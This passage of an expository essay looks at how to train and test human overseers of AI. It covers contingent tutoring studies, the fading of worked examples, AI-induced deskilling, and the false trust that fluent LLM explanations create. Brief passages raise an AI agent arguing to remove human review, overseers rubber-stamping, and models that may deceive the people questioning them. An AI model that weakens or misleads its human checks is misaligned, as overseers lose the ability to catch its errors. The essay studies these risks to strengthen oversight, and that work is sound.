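Hou and colleagues compared three tutors, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. An unrestricted assistant answered questions and wrote code on request. A question-only tutor only asked questions, except that a safety rule made it give an answer when a learner said they were giving up or had gone through too many rounds. The contingent tutor followed the ladder and had the same safety rule.

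The participants were adults recruited through social media, mostly in their early twenties, and 28 of them had never used Python. Each participant wrote a bus-fare calculator, a pizza-order program and a staffing roster, with a different tutor for each task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the order of the tutors varied. Of the 162 people who began, 131 completed all three tasks and were included in the analysis.

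| | Contingent tutor | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to write something | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Sessions in which it put its own work into the learner's workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Complete programs it wrote in the chat, per session | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Learner's messages per session | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
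| Learner's rating of effort, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Learner's rating of frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions in which it surrendered the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

Learners reported working harder with the contingent tutor than with the unrestricted assistant, although they didn't find the tasks any more complex. They were less frustrated with it than with the question-only tutor, and asked it to write things about twice as often. The contingent tutor also wrote more code than the unrestricted assistant (25 lines per session compared with 15), usually in pieces as the learner settled each decision.

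The last row of the table is easy to misread because it counts different events for the two tutors than for the unrestricted assistant. Hou and colleagues counted a surrender by either tutor whenever the safety rule took effect, but for the assistant they counted sessions in which it produced a complete program. The contingent tutor surrendered the full answer in 8 sessions (6.1%), compared with 21 (about one in six) for the question-only tutor, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). But the contingent tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the assistant did, so the 6.1% measures how often learners got an answer by giving up or running out of rounds, and is a poor measure of how often they received finished code.

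Nor does it count the single decisions that the tutor gave away. Learners took up the first ask 37.0% of the time, the second 27.5% and the third 21.8%. If those rates applied to one decision in sequence, the chance of getting through all three asks without success would be

0.630 × 0.725 × 0.782 = 0.36,

so roughly one decision in three would end in a plain answer. An overseer with four decisions to make could expect the AI to settle at least one of them.

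The experiment provides no evidence about lasting learning. Hou and colleagues did not test knowledge, either immediately or later, and they included only people whose programs passed, so anyone who quit because a tutor annoyed them is missing from the results. Learners rated their understanding of the solution higher with the contingent tutor than with the question-only one (3.66 against 3.40), but self-ratings are weak evidence. The gap between the contingent tutor and the unrestricted assistant was small enough to be chance. Hou and colleagues suggest running CoMeT for a whole course, then giving a delayed test without the tutor and a task that requires transfer.

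### Grounds for reducing help

The contingent tutor reduced its help 551 times, and Hou and colleagues examined 515 of those occasions. The learner had answered the tutor's question in only 282 of them. In most of the others, the learner had pasted in a revised plan or program without replying, and in some the learner had said everything was fine or asked the tutor to decide.

Hou and colleagues judged whether reducing help had been safe by checking how many of the remaining decisions the tutor later had to reveal. A lower figure is better.

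| What the learner had done | Open decisions | Later given away |
|---|---|---|
| Explained a decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said they were fine | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked the tutor to decide | 86 | 33.7% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor can safely reduce help when the learner's message is aimed at the decision in question, even if the message contains little detail. Across all messages, the tutor later gave away 28.8% of decisions after messages aimed at the decision and 40.3% after messages that were not.

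That conclusion rests on very few cases, since the misses covered only 72 open decisions, including the 20 in the last row of the table. Without those 20, the tutor gave away about 16 of the remaining 52, or 31%, which is close to the figure for aimed messages. The data do support a narrower warning that a long, careful answer to the wrong question is a bad sign. CoMeT could miss this because it treated a long message as a sign of progress when its other checks were unclear.

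The outcome measure is a bigger problem for overseers. The tutor gives away a decision only after the learner has failed to take up several rounds of help. A learner who says "it's fine" and stops asking may never reach that point, and would then count as a success without having understood anything. Under the same coding rules, asking the tutor to make the decision also counts as a request aimed at that decision. For oversight, the tutor should ask for something it can check, such as a prediction or the location of a fault, before it reduces help. If the overseer corrects a fault without replying, the correction can serve as the answer.

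### One review under the rule

This is an invented illustration, with no real bank or data behind it. An AI agent argues that a bank can stop having staff review refunds under £100. Last year the reviewers stopped 12 fraudulent refunds, which together were worth less than the reviewers' pay. The overseer has four decisions to make:

1. whether the 12 frauds are all that happened or only those the reviewers caught
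2. whether past losses predict losses once the reviews stop
3. whether the £100 limit really keeps losses small
4. what result would show that the change was a mistake

The tutor follows CoMeT's ladder, but it reduces help only when the overseer addresses the right decision and gives a usable answer.

| Step | What the overseer does | Still open | How the tutor responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks where to begin | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rung 1: asks what the 12 counts and points to the note under the figures |
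| 2 | Replies that it counts only frauds the reviewers caught | 2, 3, 4 | Rung 1 on decision 2: asks whether the past predicts the future here and points to the dates of the data |
| 3 | Says the savings look right | 2, 3, 4 | Help rises to rung 2: adds the hint that reviewers were at work the whole time |
| 4 | Asks how many people do the reviews | 2, 3, 4 | Gives the number and leaves the rung unchanged |
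| 5 | Says they still can't see a problem | 2, 3, 4 | Help rises to rung 3: describes a shop that dismisses its guard because thefts were rare while the guard was there |
| 6 | Replies that fraud may have been low because of the reviews | 3, 4 | Help falls to rung 1, on decision 3: asks what the limit lets through and points to its wording |
| 7 | Writes a careful paragraph about staff costs | 3, 4 | Help rises to rung 2: adds the hint that the rule looks at each refund separately |
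| 8 | Says they are stuck | 3, 4 | Help rises to rung 3: describes an employee who splits one large purchase into several to avoid needing approval |
| 9 | Asks the tutor to decide | 4 | Plain answer: a thief could take £1,900 as 20 refunds of £95, and nobody would look at any of them |
| 10 | Says "OK" | 4 | Rung 1 on decision 4: asks what would show the change had failed and points to the monthly loss report |
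| 11 | Proposes restoring the reviews if monthly losses exceed what the reviews cost | none | Ends the session |

At step 7, a tutor that looked only at length would mistake the long paragraph for progress. At step 10, the published algorithm would still be above rung 3 and would answer the fourth decision too. The version here resets the rung for each new decision.

The overseer worked out every decision except the third of the four. Only the tutor has judged that one so far, and if the tutor is the same AI that wrote the argument, nobody has checked the point independently. The bank should record it as unreviewed and pass it to a second person. The plain answer is still useful because it lets the overseer finish the session and shows what to practise next.

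The ladder also depended on someone knowing the four weak points in advance. An AI that overlooked the possibility of splitting refunds when it wrote the argument would probably leave it off the list too.

### A model that teaches people about itself

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a model teaches people about itself, including ideas that people don't have yet. Interpretability researchers usually inspect the parts of a network. In the agentic kind, the model holds a long conversation with a person and offers unrequested explanations when it judges that the person needs them.

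The model and the person each form a picture of the other. The model's picture might be only what it remembers from the conversation, or an explicit record of what the person has understood and where they are confused. Without a picture of the person, the model has to guess what to explain, and Kim and colleagues expect it to rely on "luck or verbosity". Kim and colleagues also value the person's picture of the model, even when it doesn't help with the task at hand, because it gives people a better chance of keeping up as models change.

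Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, a model trained on a project's whole history, including code changes, failed experiments and discussions, works out what the developers are missing and suggests where to look. In another, researchers question a model while they alter parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. If the model's explanation didn't fit the effects of the alteration, the mismatch would stand out. Kim and colleagues think other methods suit high-stakes work better when a model may be deceiving people.

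Kim and colleagues also explain why such teaching is hard to evaluate. A conventional explanation, such as a picture with the important pixels highlighted, is the same for everyone, so a hundred people can judge it. In a conversation, the learner's replies are part of the method, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Even people with the same training would steer the lesson differently, and a small change in wording can change the model's reply a lot, so researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or change only one thing in it. A written summary at the end would at least give other people something to check.

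Models also often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but struggle to state the rules. Even a cooperative model could therefore teach a false account of itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that the person and the model investigate together, with the person proposing new cases and the model showing what it would do with them.

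Researchers can't observe either side's picture directly, but they can use the prediction test described earlier. When the model can't supply answers to compare with, they can look for better results in the task itself, such as a higher chess rating. Kim and colleagues would also use language models as stand-ins for learners, since human trials are slow and expensive. That may help rule out bad designs, but *KnowSim* found that simulated users don't always match real people's preferences.

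The entanglement matters less when testing whether a tutor works at all. Researchers can randomly assign some people to a conversation and others to a fixed text on the same material, then give everyone the same unaided test. StudentBench compared its tutors in much this way, though every conversation was different. Finding out which moves in the conversation helped is much harder. To learn whether a hint works better than a question, researchers would have to make the tutor choose between them at random when a learner gets stuck, then compare how those learners handle a similar difficulty later, without help.

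## Withdrawing help

An engineer who reaches the right verdict with a tutor's hints may not be able to reach it without them, and the only way to find out is to take the hints away. Withdrawing help also lets the engineer practice the steps the tutor had been supplying. If the tutor always works out where a change could fail, for example, the engineer may never learn to do it.

In *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning*, dos Santos and Birdwell (2025) argue that AI makes this problem worse because it is always available. A human teacher gives less help as a student improves, but a chatbot keeps giving as much as the student asks for. They call the result a "Zone of No Development", in which learners feel comfortable and produce good work but stop improving. They propose that each course include a phase in which students work with pencil and paper and no AI.

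The argument includes no data. Pea would let people keep some tools permanently, but a tutor eventually has to withdraw help with judging the AI's own work, and needs to decide in what order and how fast.

### Removing one step at a time

Teachers usually move beginners from studying solutions to producing them by following each worked example with a whole problem. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, thought the jump from example to problem was too abrupt. They gave learners a complete example, then one with a step missing, then one with two steps missing, and so on until only the problem was left.

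They first tried this in two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of the German school system. The pupils learned to calculate what it costs to run electrical devices, using four tasks with three steps each. In the fading class, the first task was fully worked, the second lacked its last step, the third lacked its last two, and the fourth lacked all three. The other class studied a fully worked task and then solved one with no steps given, and did this twice. Pupils in both classes had to supply six of the 12 steps.

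| Average score | Fading (20 pupils) | Example, then problem (15 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 24% | 24% |
| Similar problems, two days after | 79% | 62% |
| Problems with a different structure, two days after | 36% | 21% |

The gap on similar problems is about 0.65 standard deviations. On problems with a different structure it is about 0.45, which could easily be chance with only 35 pupils. One of the researchers taught both classes and knew which one the researchers expected to do better. The researchers also had not assigned pupils to the classes at random.

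A second experiment fixed some of these weaknesses. Renkl and colleagues randomly assigned 54 psychology students to fading or to example-problem pairs and taught them probability by computer. Fading again helped with similar problems, apparently because students made fewer mistakes while learning. In 2003, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill called the benefit on similar problems reliable in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*. But an overseer also needs to handle an AI's next argument, which may have a different structure from the last one.

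The school experiment removed the last steps first, which is called backward fading, while the computer experiment removed the first steps first. Both orders worked, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show which is better. The case for backward fading is that learners who supply only the last step can see a correct solution up to that point and what the step has to achieve.

A bank could fade its code reviews in the same way:

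| Review | What should the change do? | Where could it fail? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| 2 | Tutor | Tutor | Engineer |
| 3 | Tutor | Engineer | Engineer |
| 4 | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |

This order carries a risk that a physics lesson doesn't. At the second review, the engineer gives a verdict based on someone else's analysis, as a rubber-stamping overseer already does. If the bank ended the course there, it would have trained people to approve work without checking it themselves. The bank might do better to have engineers take over the search for faults first, though nobody seems to have tested that order on overseers.

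### Letting results set the pace

A fixed schedule hands over the next step whether or not the learner is ready. The mastery estimate described earlier shows how much this can matter. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, a learner with an estimate of p gets a step right with probability

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

At an estimate of 0.3, the chance of getting a step right is 0.41, so the learner would get all three steps of a problem right only about 7% of the time (0.41 cubed). At 0.95, the chance is 0.865 for each step and 65% for the whole problem. A schedule that has learners do the whole problem on the fourth task may suit the learner at 0.95, but the learner at 0.3 would mostly practise making mistakes.

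Adaptive fading withdraws help only when there is evidence that the learner is ready. In one laboratory and one classroom experiment, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, compared three versions of a Cognitive Tutor. One gave students only problems, one faded worked examples on a fixed schedule, and one faded them according to how well each student understood the examples. Adaptive fading produced the best learning, followed by fixed fading. In a separate experiment on electrical circuits, high-school students took on more of the solution only after succeeding with the previous part. They remembered more than students on a fixed schedule and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems, without spending more time.

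The Cognitive Tutor is a strong baseline because it already responds to every step. *The worked-example effect* reports two earlier experiments that also added faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor. Students reached a similar level of skill in less time. The same result would be useful for overseers with little time to train.

Adaptive fading can also restore help. Hou and colleagues note in their review of earlier tutors that some systems bring back a worked step when the mastery estimate falls. Their own system, CoMeT, cuts its help as soon as a learner takes up a hint, so a single lucky message can trigger the cut. A mastery estimate changes more slowly because it draws on a record of past answers.

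### When guidance gets in the way

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder them if it continues once they are more advanced, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Studying examples works very well early on, but solving problems works better later. Renkl and Atkinson explain why in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*. As people learn, the same material takes less effort, which leaves more attention for solving problems.

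An explanation gives someone who already knows the method more text to read and compare with what they know. A senior engineer who has to read ten lines on how rounding works may have less attention left for the one line that is wrong. The same engineer may be a beginner at other parts of the AI's work, so a tutor should withdraw help gradually and separately for each skill. It could also hide its explanations until the overseer has made an attempt.

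### What 144 experiments found about fading

Brian Belland and three colleagues tested the theory more broadly in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), a meta-analysis of 144 experiments with 333 results. Learners with computer-based help scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those without it, and the effect was largest among adults. But the effect did not detectably depend on whether the help faded.

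| How the help changed | Results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It faded | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| It increased when needed | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| It did both | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| It stayed the same | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

The results suggest that help doesn't have to fade to be effective. About two-thirds of them came from help that never changed, and learners gained nearly half a standard deviation from it.

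This isn't strong evidence that fading is useless, because fading was so rare. The difference between the first row and the last is 0.16, but the intervals in the table imply that the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.41. The upper end would be as large as the benefit of a good tutoring programme. The experiments also differed in their subjects, learners and software, and such differences could have hidden a benefit of fading or created a false one.

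Poor timing is another possible explanation. Some programs faded help on a fixed schedule or when the learner clicked a button, regardless of how well the learner was doing. Two smaller analyses by Belland's group had given this explanation some support. In *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2015), help that faded on a fixed schedule did worse than help that never faded. In *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, which covered 35 studies, help that followed the learner's performance beat fixed fading. But in the full analysis, the 13 results for help that changed on a fixed schedule averaged 0.62, compared with 0.47 for help that followed performance, and that difference was not significant either. The earlier pattern was probably noise, since it reversed when more studies were included.

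Belland, Walker and Kim (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis*, say that scaffolding should leave people able to do the task on their own. Tests in this field range from stating definitions to solving new problems, and those that require only definitions don't show whether a learner can work alone.

So an institution shouldn't expect fading alone to raise its overseers' test scores much. The stronger reason to fade help is that someone eventually sees the overseer work without it.

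### When the help disappears at once

Most people who use AI at work don't have its help withdrawn gradually. They have the full system until it fails or someone forbids it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) brings together several studies of what people can do once they lose that help.

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or with no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ChatGPT got practice grades 48% higher but scored 17% lower in exams that everyone took without AI. The tutor also raised practice grades, without that drop in exam scores.

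The hints seem to have prevented the harm because students still had to do the work. That fits the meta-analysis, in which people still learned something from help that never faded. But preventing harm is not enough for overseers, whose training is worth the time only if it leaves them better than before.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among software developers learning a new Python library. Those who used AI scored lower on average in a quiz afterwards. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug their code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

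Those students and developers were learning something new, but a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that people can also lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study compares two periods, a change in the patients or in which procedures went without AI could explain some of the drop. The result is still worrying for overseers, because these doctors were already trained and were spotting things by eye, as many overseers do.

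Other experiments have found the same general pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes repeated findings that AI raises task performance while unaided ability stays flat or falls, with results that depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper also warns that these findings don't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' records show how much people produce with AI, but not whether they are learning.

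### People who practise with AI and still improve

Yao's own study found more mixed results. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also entered two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in users' practice: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick fixes.

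Among users who never reached the elite competitions, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Signs of AI use one standard deviation stronger went with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. The link was weaker among users who did reach those competitions, and could have been chance. Among people who took up programming contests in the AI era and reached the university competition, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores in the finals, where AI was banned (p = 0.055).

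Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who use it to practise and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, so some of the finalists may have shifted towards this style because they had got better. Yao partly answers this by showing that the link is weaker among people who started before AI tools existed. The ratings may also overstate the ability of people who relied on AI, because Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests.

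Other studies in Yao's review also had mixed results. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. After three months of drafting with AI, senior patent lawyers did better than a comparison group on a task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but had more very good and more very poor results. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, mostly at lower levels. The computer served as an opponent, so the players still had to choose every move.

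These results suggest that what people do while they have the AI's help matters at least as much as when that help is withdrawn. An overseer who reads the AI's verdict first and then looks for reasons to agree is more like the developers who had the AI write their code than like the chess players.

### If the AI keeps improving

Fading schedules end with the learner working alone, but an overseer of AI may never reach that point, because each new model can again make the work too hard to do without help.

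One option is to aim for full independence on a fixed core of skills that stay useful when the model changes. For the bank's engineer, the core might include knowing what a refund should do, checking that money leaving one account arrives in another, and reading a loss report. The fading experiments give the most support for these skills, because the next problem will often resemble the last.

It is hard to know what belongs in the core, though. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they read documentation less and learned fewer programming languages, or learned them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. They also reported spending less time breaking problems into parts, and the researchers don't know whether that skill matters for directing AI. A bank could test what its engineers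 need to know by planting faults and checking which gaps in knowledge cause them to miss some, then revise the core as the results change.

The core also leaves out the newest and strangest parts of the AI's work, where an overseer is most likely to need help.

### Regular practice without the AI

A second option is to let people use AI most of the time but regularly make them work without it. The World Economic Forum piece recommends this for knowledge workers, comparing them to pilots who have to fly without autopilot, but cites no trial showing that it works. The closest evidence is the university contest, whose finalists could practise with AI but had to qualify without it. Yao also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee's suggestion to allow unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. Knowing they will be tested without AI may encourage people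 to practise properly, but Yao's data can't separate that effect from the effect of selecting the best contestants.

In the colonoscopy study, doctors still carried out some procedures without AI, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it, so withdrawing help casually may not preserve overseers' skills. The study doesn't show how much unaided work would have been enough, or whether feedback on what the doctors had missed would have helped.

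A bank would also need a lot of test items to notice such a decline. Suppose its engineer catches 60% of planted faults and then loses skill in the same proportion as the doctors, about a fifth. The rate would fall to about 47%. With 20 planted faults a month, the standard error of one month's result is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points,

so a drop of 13 points could easily be luck. If the bank compared two six-month periods with 120 faults in each, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the same drop would stand out. By then the engineer would have been approving real changes with reduced skill for months. Pooling the results of several engineers would reveal a general decline sooner.

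Practice of this kind can only preserve what people can do alone, so it can't prepare them to check a proof or program that no person could follow without help.

### Permanent joint work

For that work, the overseer may have to keep the AI's help for good. This is what Pea calls distributed intelligence, and the problem is to make sure that the person contributes something. The bank can test this by planting faults and comparing the AI's automatic checker alone with the checker and engineer together:

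engineer's part = (share caught together − share caught by AI alone) / (1 − share caught by AI alone).

If the checker catches 70% and the two together catch 82%, the engineer's score is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4, meaning the engineer catches 40% of what the checker misses. An engineer who always agrees with the checker scores zero, and one who persuades the team to dismiss correct alarms can score below zero.

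Suppose a better checker then catches 90% of faults alone and 92% with the engineer. The joint result is the best yet, but the engineer now catches only 20% of the faults the checker misses, half the earlier share. Either the engineer has become less careful or the remaining faults are harder to see. The bank can find out which by testing the engineer on new faults that are as hard as the old ones.

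Some evidence suggests that the person's part does shrink. In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues that Yao describes, advice from AI made each person more accurate but people's answers more alike. They lost some of the knowledge they had and the AI lacked, and groups working with AI became far less effective than groups without it. Recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped making an effort and stopped improving. The danger is therefore probably greatest when the AI is good, which is also when an institution will be most inclined to rely on it.

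Having overseers write down their own view before they see the AI's is a precaution that takes little effort. Yao's review includes a study in which physicians thought more critically when an AI's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more superficially when it agreed. Overseers can only notice a conflict if they have already formed a view. For work far above their level, that view might cover only part of the question, such as what the result should imply in a simple case.

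The bank could combine all of this by training its engineers until they can handle the core without help, scheduling tests without AI for the reviews they can still do alone, and measuring how much they contribute to the rest. If an engineer's contribution stays near zero even after training, one machine is checking another, and the bank shouldn't count the engineer's signature as a safeguard.

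## Testing whether the understanding is real

The bank can measure what its engineers catch, but each engineer also decides many times a day when they understand a change well enough to approve it. They mostly judge this by feel, and they stop reading too early if they feel they understand the change before they actually do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items. They wrote out how four of these items work, step by step, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required knowing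 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. The drop was about half a standard deviation (0.49) in two of the original studies. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is probably because people who try to recall a capital find out at once whether they know it. Someone who knows that a zipper's slider pushes the teeth together has a true but partial explanation, and may not notice how much is missing. An overseer can likewise follow an AI's argument at one level and miss everything below it.

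Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) list several other possible causes in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. People may attend to the visible parts of a device and forget the hidden ones, or mistake what they could look up for what they know. They may also confuse what a thing does with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an example in which someone pairing a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. An engineer who has used the payment system for years could similarly confuse knowing what it does with knowing how its code works.

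Training in a subject doesn't necessarily stop people from overestimating how well they understand it. In a study by Fisher and Keil that Gaviria and Corredor describe, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday devices. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people overrate their knowledge of whatever they feel they ought to know, which would be a problem for overseers. Their experiment with 255 students found no such effect, although their earlier studies had.

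A tester could ask an overseer to explain the AI's argument and see whether the overseer then rates their own understanding lower. But Meyers and colleagues found that this drop spreads to unrelated subjects. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In a later experiment, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. So a lower rating may mean only that the overseer has become more modest. Someone has to grade the explanation itself to find out which part of the argument the overseer doesn't understand.

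### Lessons that feel worse and teach more

People also misjudge how much a lesson has taught them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split each course into two groups, and each group had one lecture and one active lesson. In the lecture, which was polished, the instructor solved the example problems. In the active lesson, the students first tried the problems together, and then the instructor showed them the solutions. The two groups had the active lesson on different topics, and both kinds of lesson used the same handouts and solutions.

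At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. Someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials had written the test from a list of learning goals. Students in the active lessons scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the lecture's smoothness for learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active lessons disjointed compared with the lecture. In both kinds of lesson, students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt they had learned more. An earlier laboratory study supports this account. People who watched a fluent lecturer expected to remember more than people who watched a halting one, but the two groups remembered the same amount.

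In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. The pattern doesn't hold in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, where students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. That fits a weaker result from Harvard, where the feeling of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. An overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of argument has less prior knowledge to draw on.

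An institution that chooses its training by asking overseers which course taught them most may therefore pick the wrong one. It could at least explain to them why effective lessons can feel worse. An instructor spent 20 minutes doing this at the start of a later physics course, and 75% of the students said afterwards that it had made them view active learning more favourably. Nobody tested whether it made them better at judging what they had learned.

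### Felt and tested understanding of AI explanations

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar gap with AI in 2021. People who had read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood how it behaved, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Language models write more fluently than those older systems. In a study published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident still, even when the answers were no more accurate. (Terence Tao has a related worry about machine-written proofs that read too smoothly.)

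Newer experiments confirm that explanations change how much people think they understand or have learned. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), model-written text beside a picture of an AI's decision raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who received explanations of their mistakes rated their learning 0.33 standard deviations higher than people who received only the correct answer. Those who worked through their mistakes in a dialogue of questions rated it higher still. Effort made people at Harvard feel they were learning less, but it doesn't always have that effect.

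Only a test can show whether a feeling of understanding is justified. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 students and recent graduates a concept to learn and a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. One group used an ordinary chatbot. The other groups used versions designed to make them think more, including one that spoke as the student's better-informed future self and one that gave hints.

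| Learning the concept | Ordinary chatbot | Future self |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, from 1 to 5 | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| The same, as a share of the scale | 91% | 83% |
| Graded understanding, from 0 to 3 | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| The same, as a share of the scale | 63% | 79% |

The gap between self-rated understanding and grade was 28 percentage points with the ordinary chatbot and 4 with the future self. The comparison is rough, since someone who rates their understanding at 5 isn't necessarily predicting a perfect grade, and the differences in grades on this task could be due to chance. The evidence from the puzzle is firmer. The group with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the group with the ordinary chatbot, which averaged 1.40 out of 4.

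*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) reports that, of three kinds of support for computing students, generative AI led to the worst quiz results but raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did. The students in Bastani's mathematics trial who learned less after practising with ChatGPT didn't notice it either.

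However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no general overconfidence. It asked 704 people to predict their scores on a six-question test. On average, people who had worked without AI answered 0.93 more questions correctly than they had predicted, and people who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant answered 0.53 more. The difference between the study's groups could easily be due to chance. Individual errors had a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions, so many people must still have overestimated themselves. A tester should measure each overseer's confidence rather than assume it is too high.

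### Judging answers that people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to an overseer's situation. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most couldn't solve. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different beside the answers:

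| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The AI's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't really support this for traces, because people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones.

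One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. Most of the gaps are smaller than that, including the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments on wrong answers. The best-supported result is that no group did well, since even the best one accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

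Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found an explanation helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. Feeling that they understood the reasoning was more closely associated with accepting the answer than with judging it correctly. Accepting an answer may also have led people to rate its explanation more favorably, since they gave the ratings after their verdicts.

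### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists are overseers too when they rely on AI to read papers, analyse data or propose theories. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that such tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions that scientists may have. Scientists may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do because an AI can explain it. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those suited to AI tools. And they may regard the AI as objective, although it reflects the views of the people who built it and wrote its training data.

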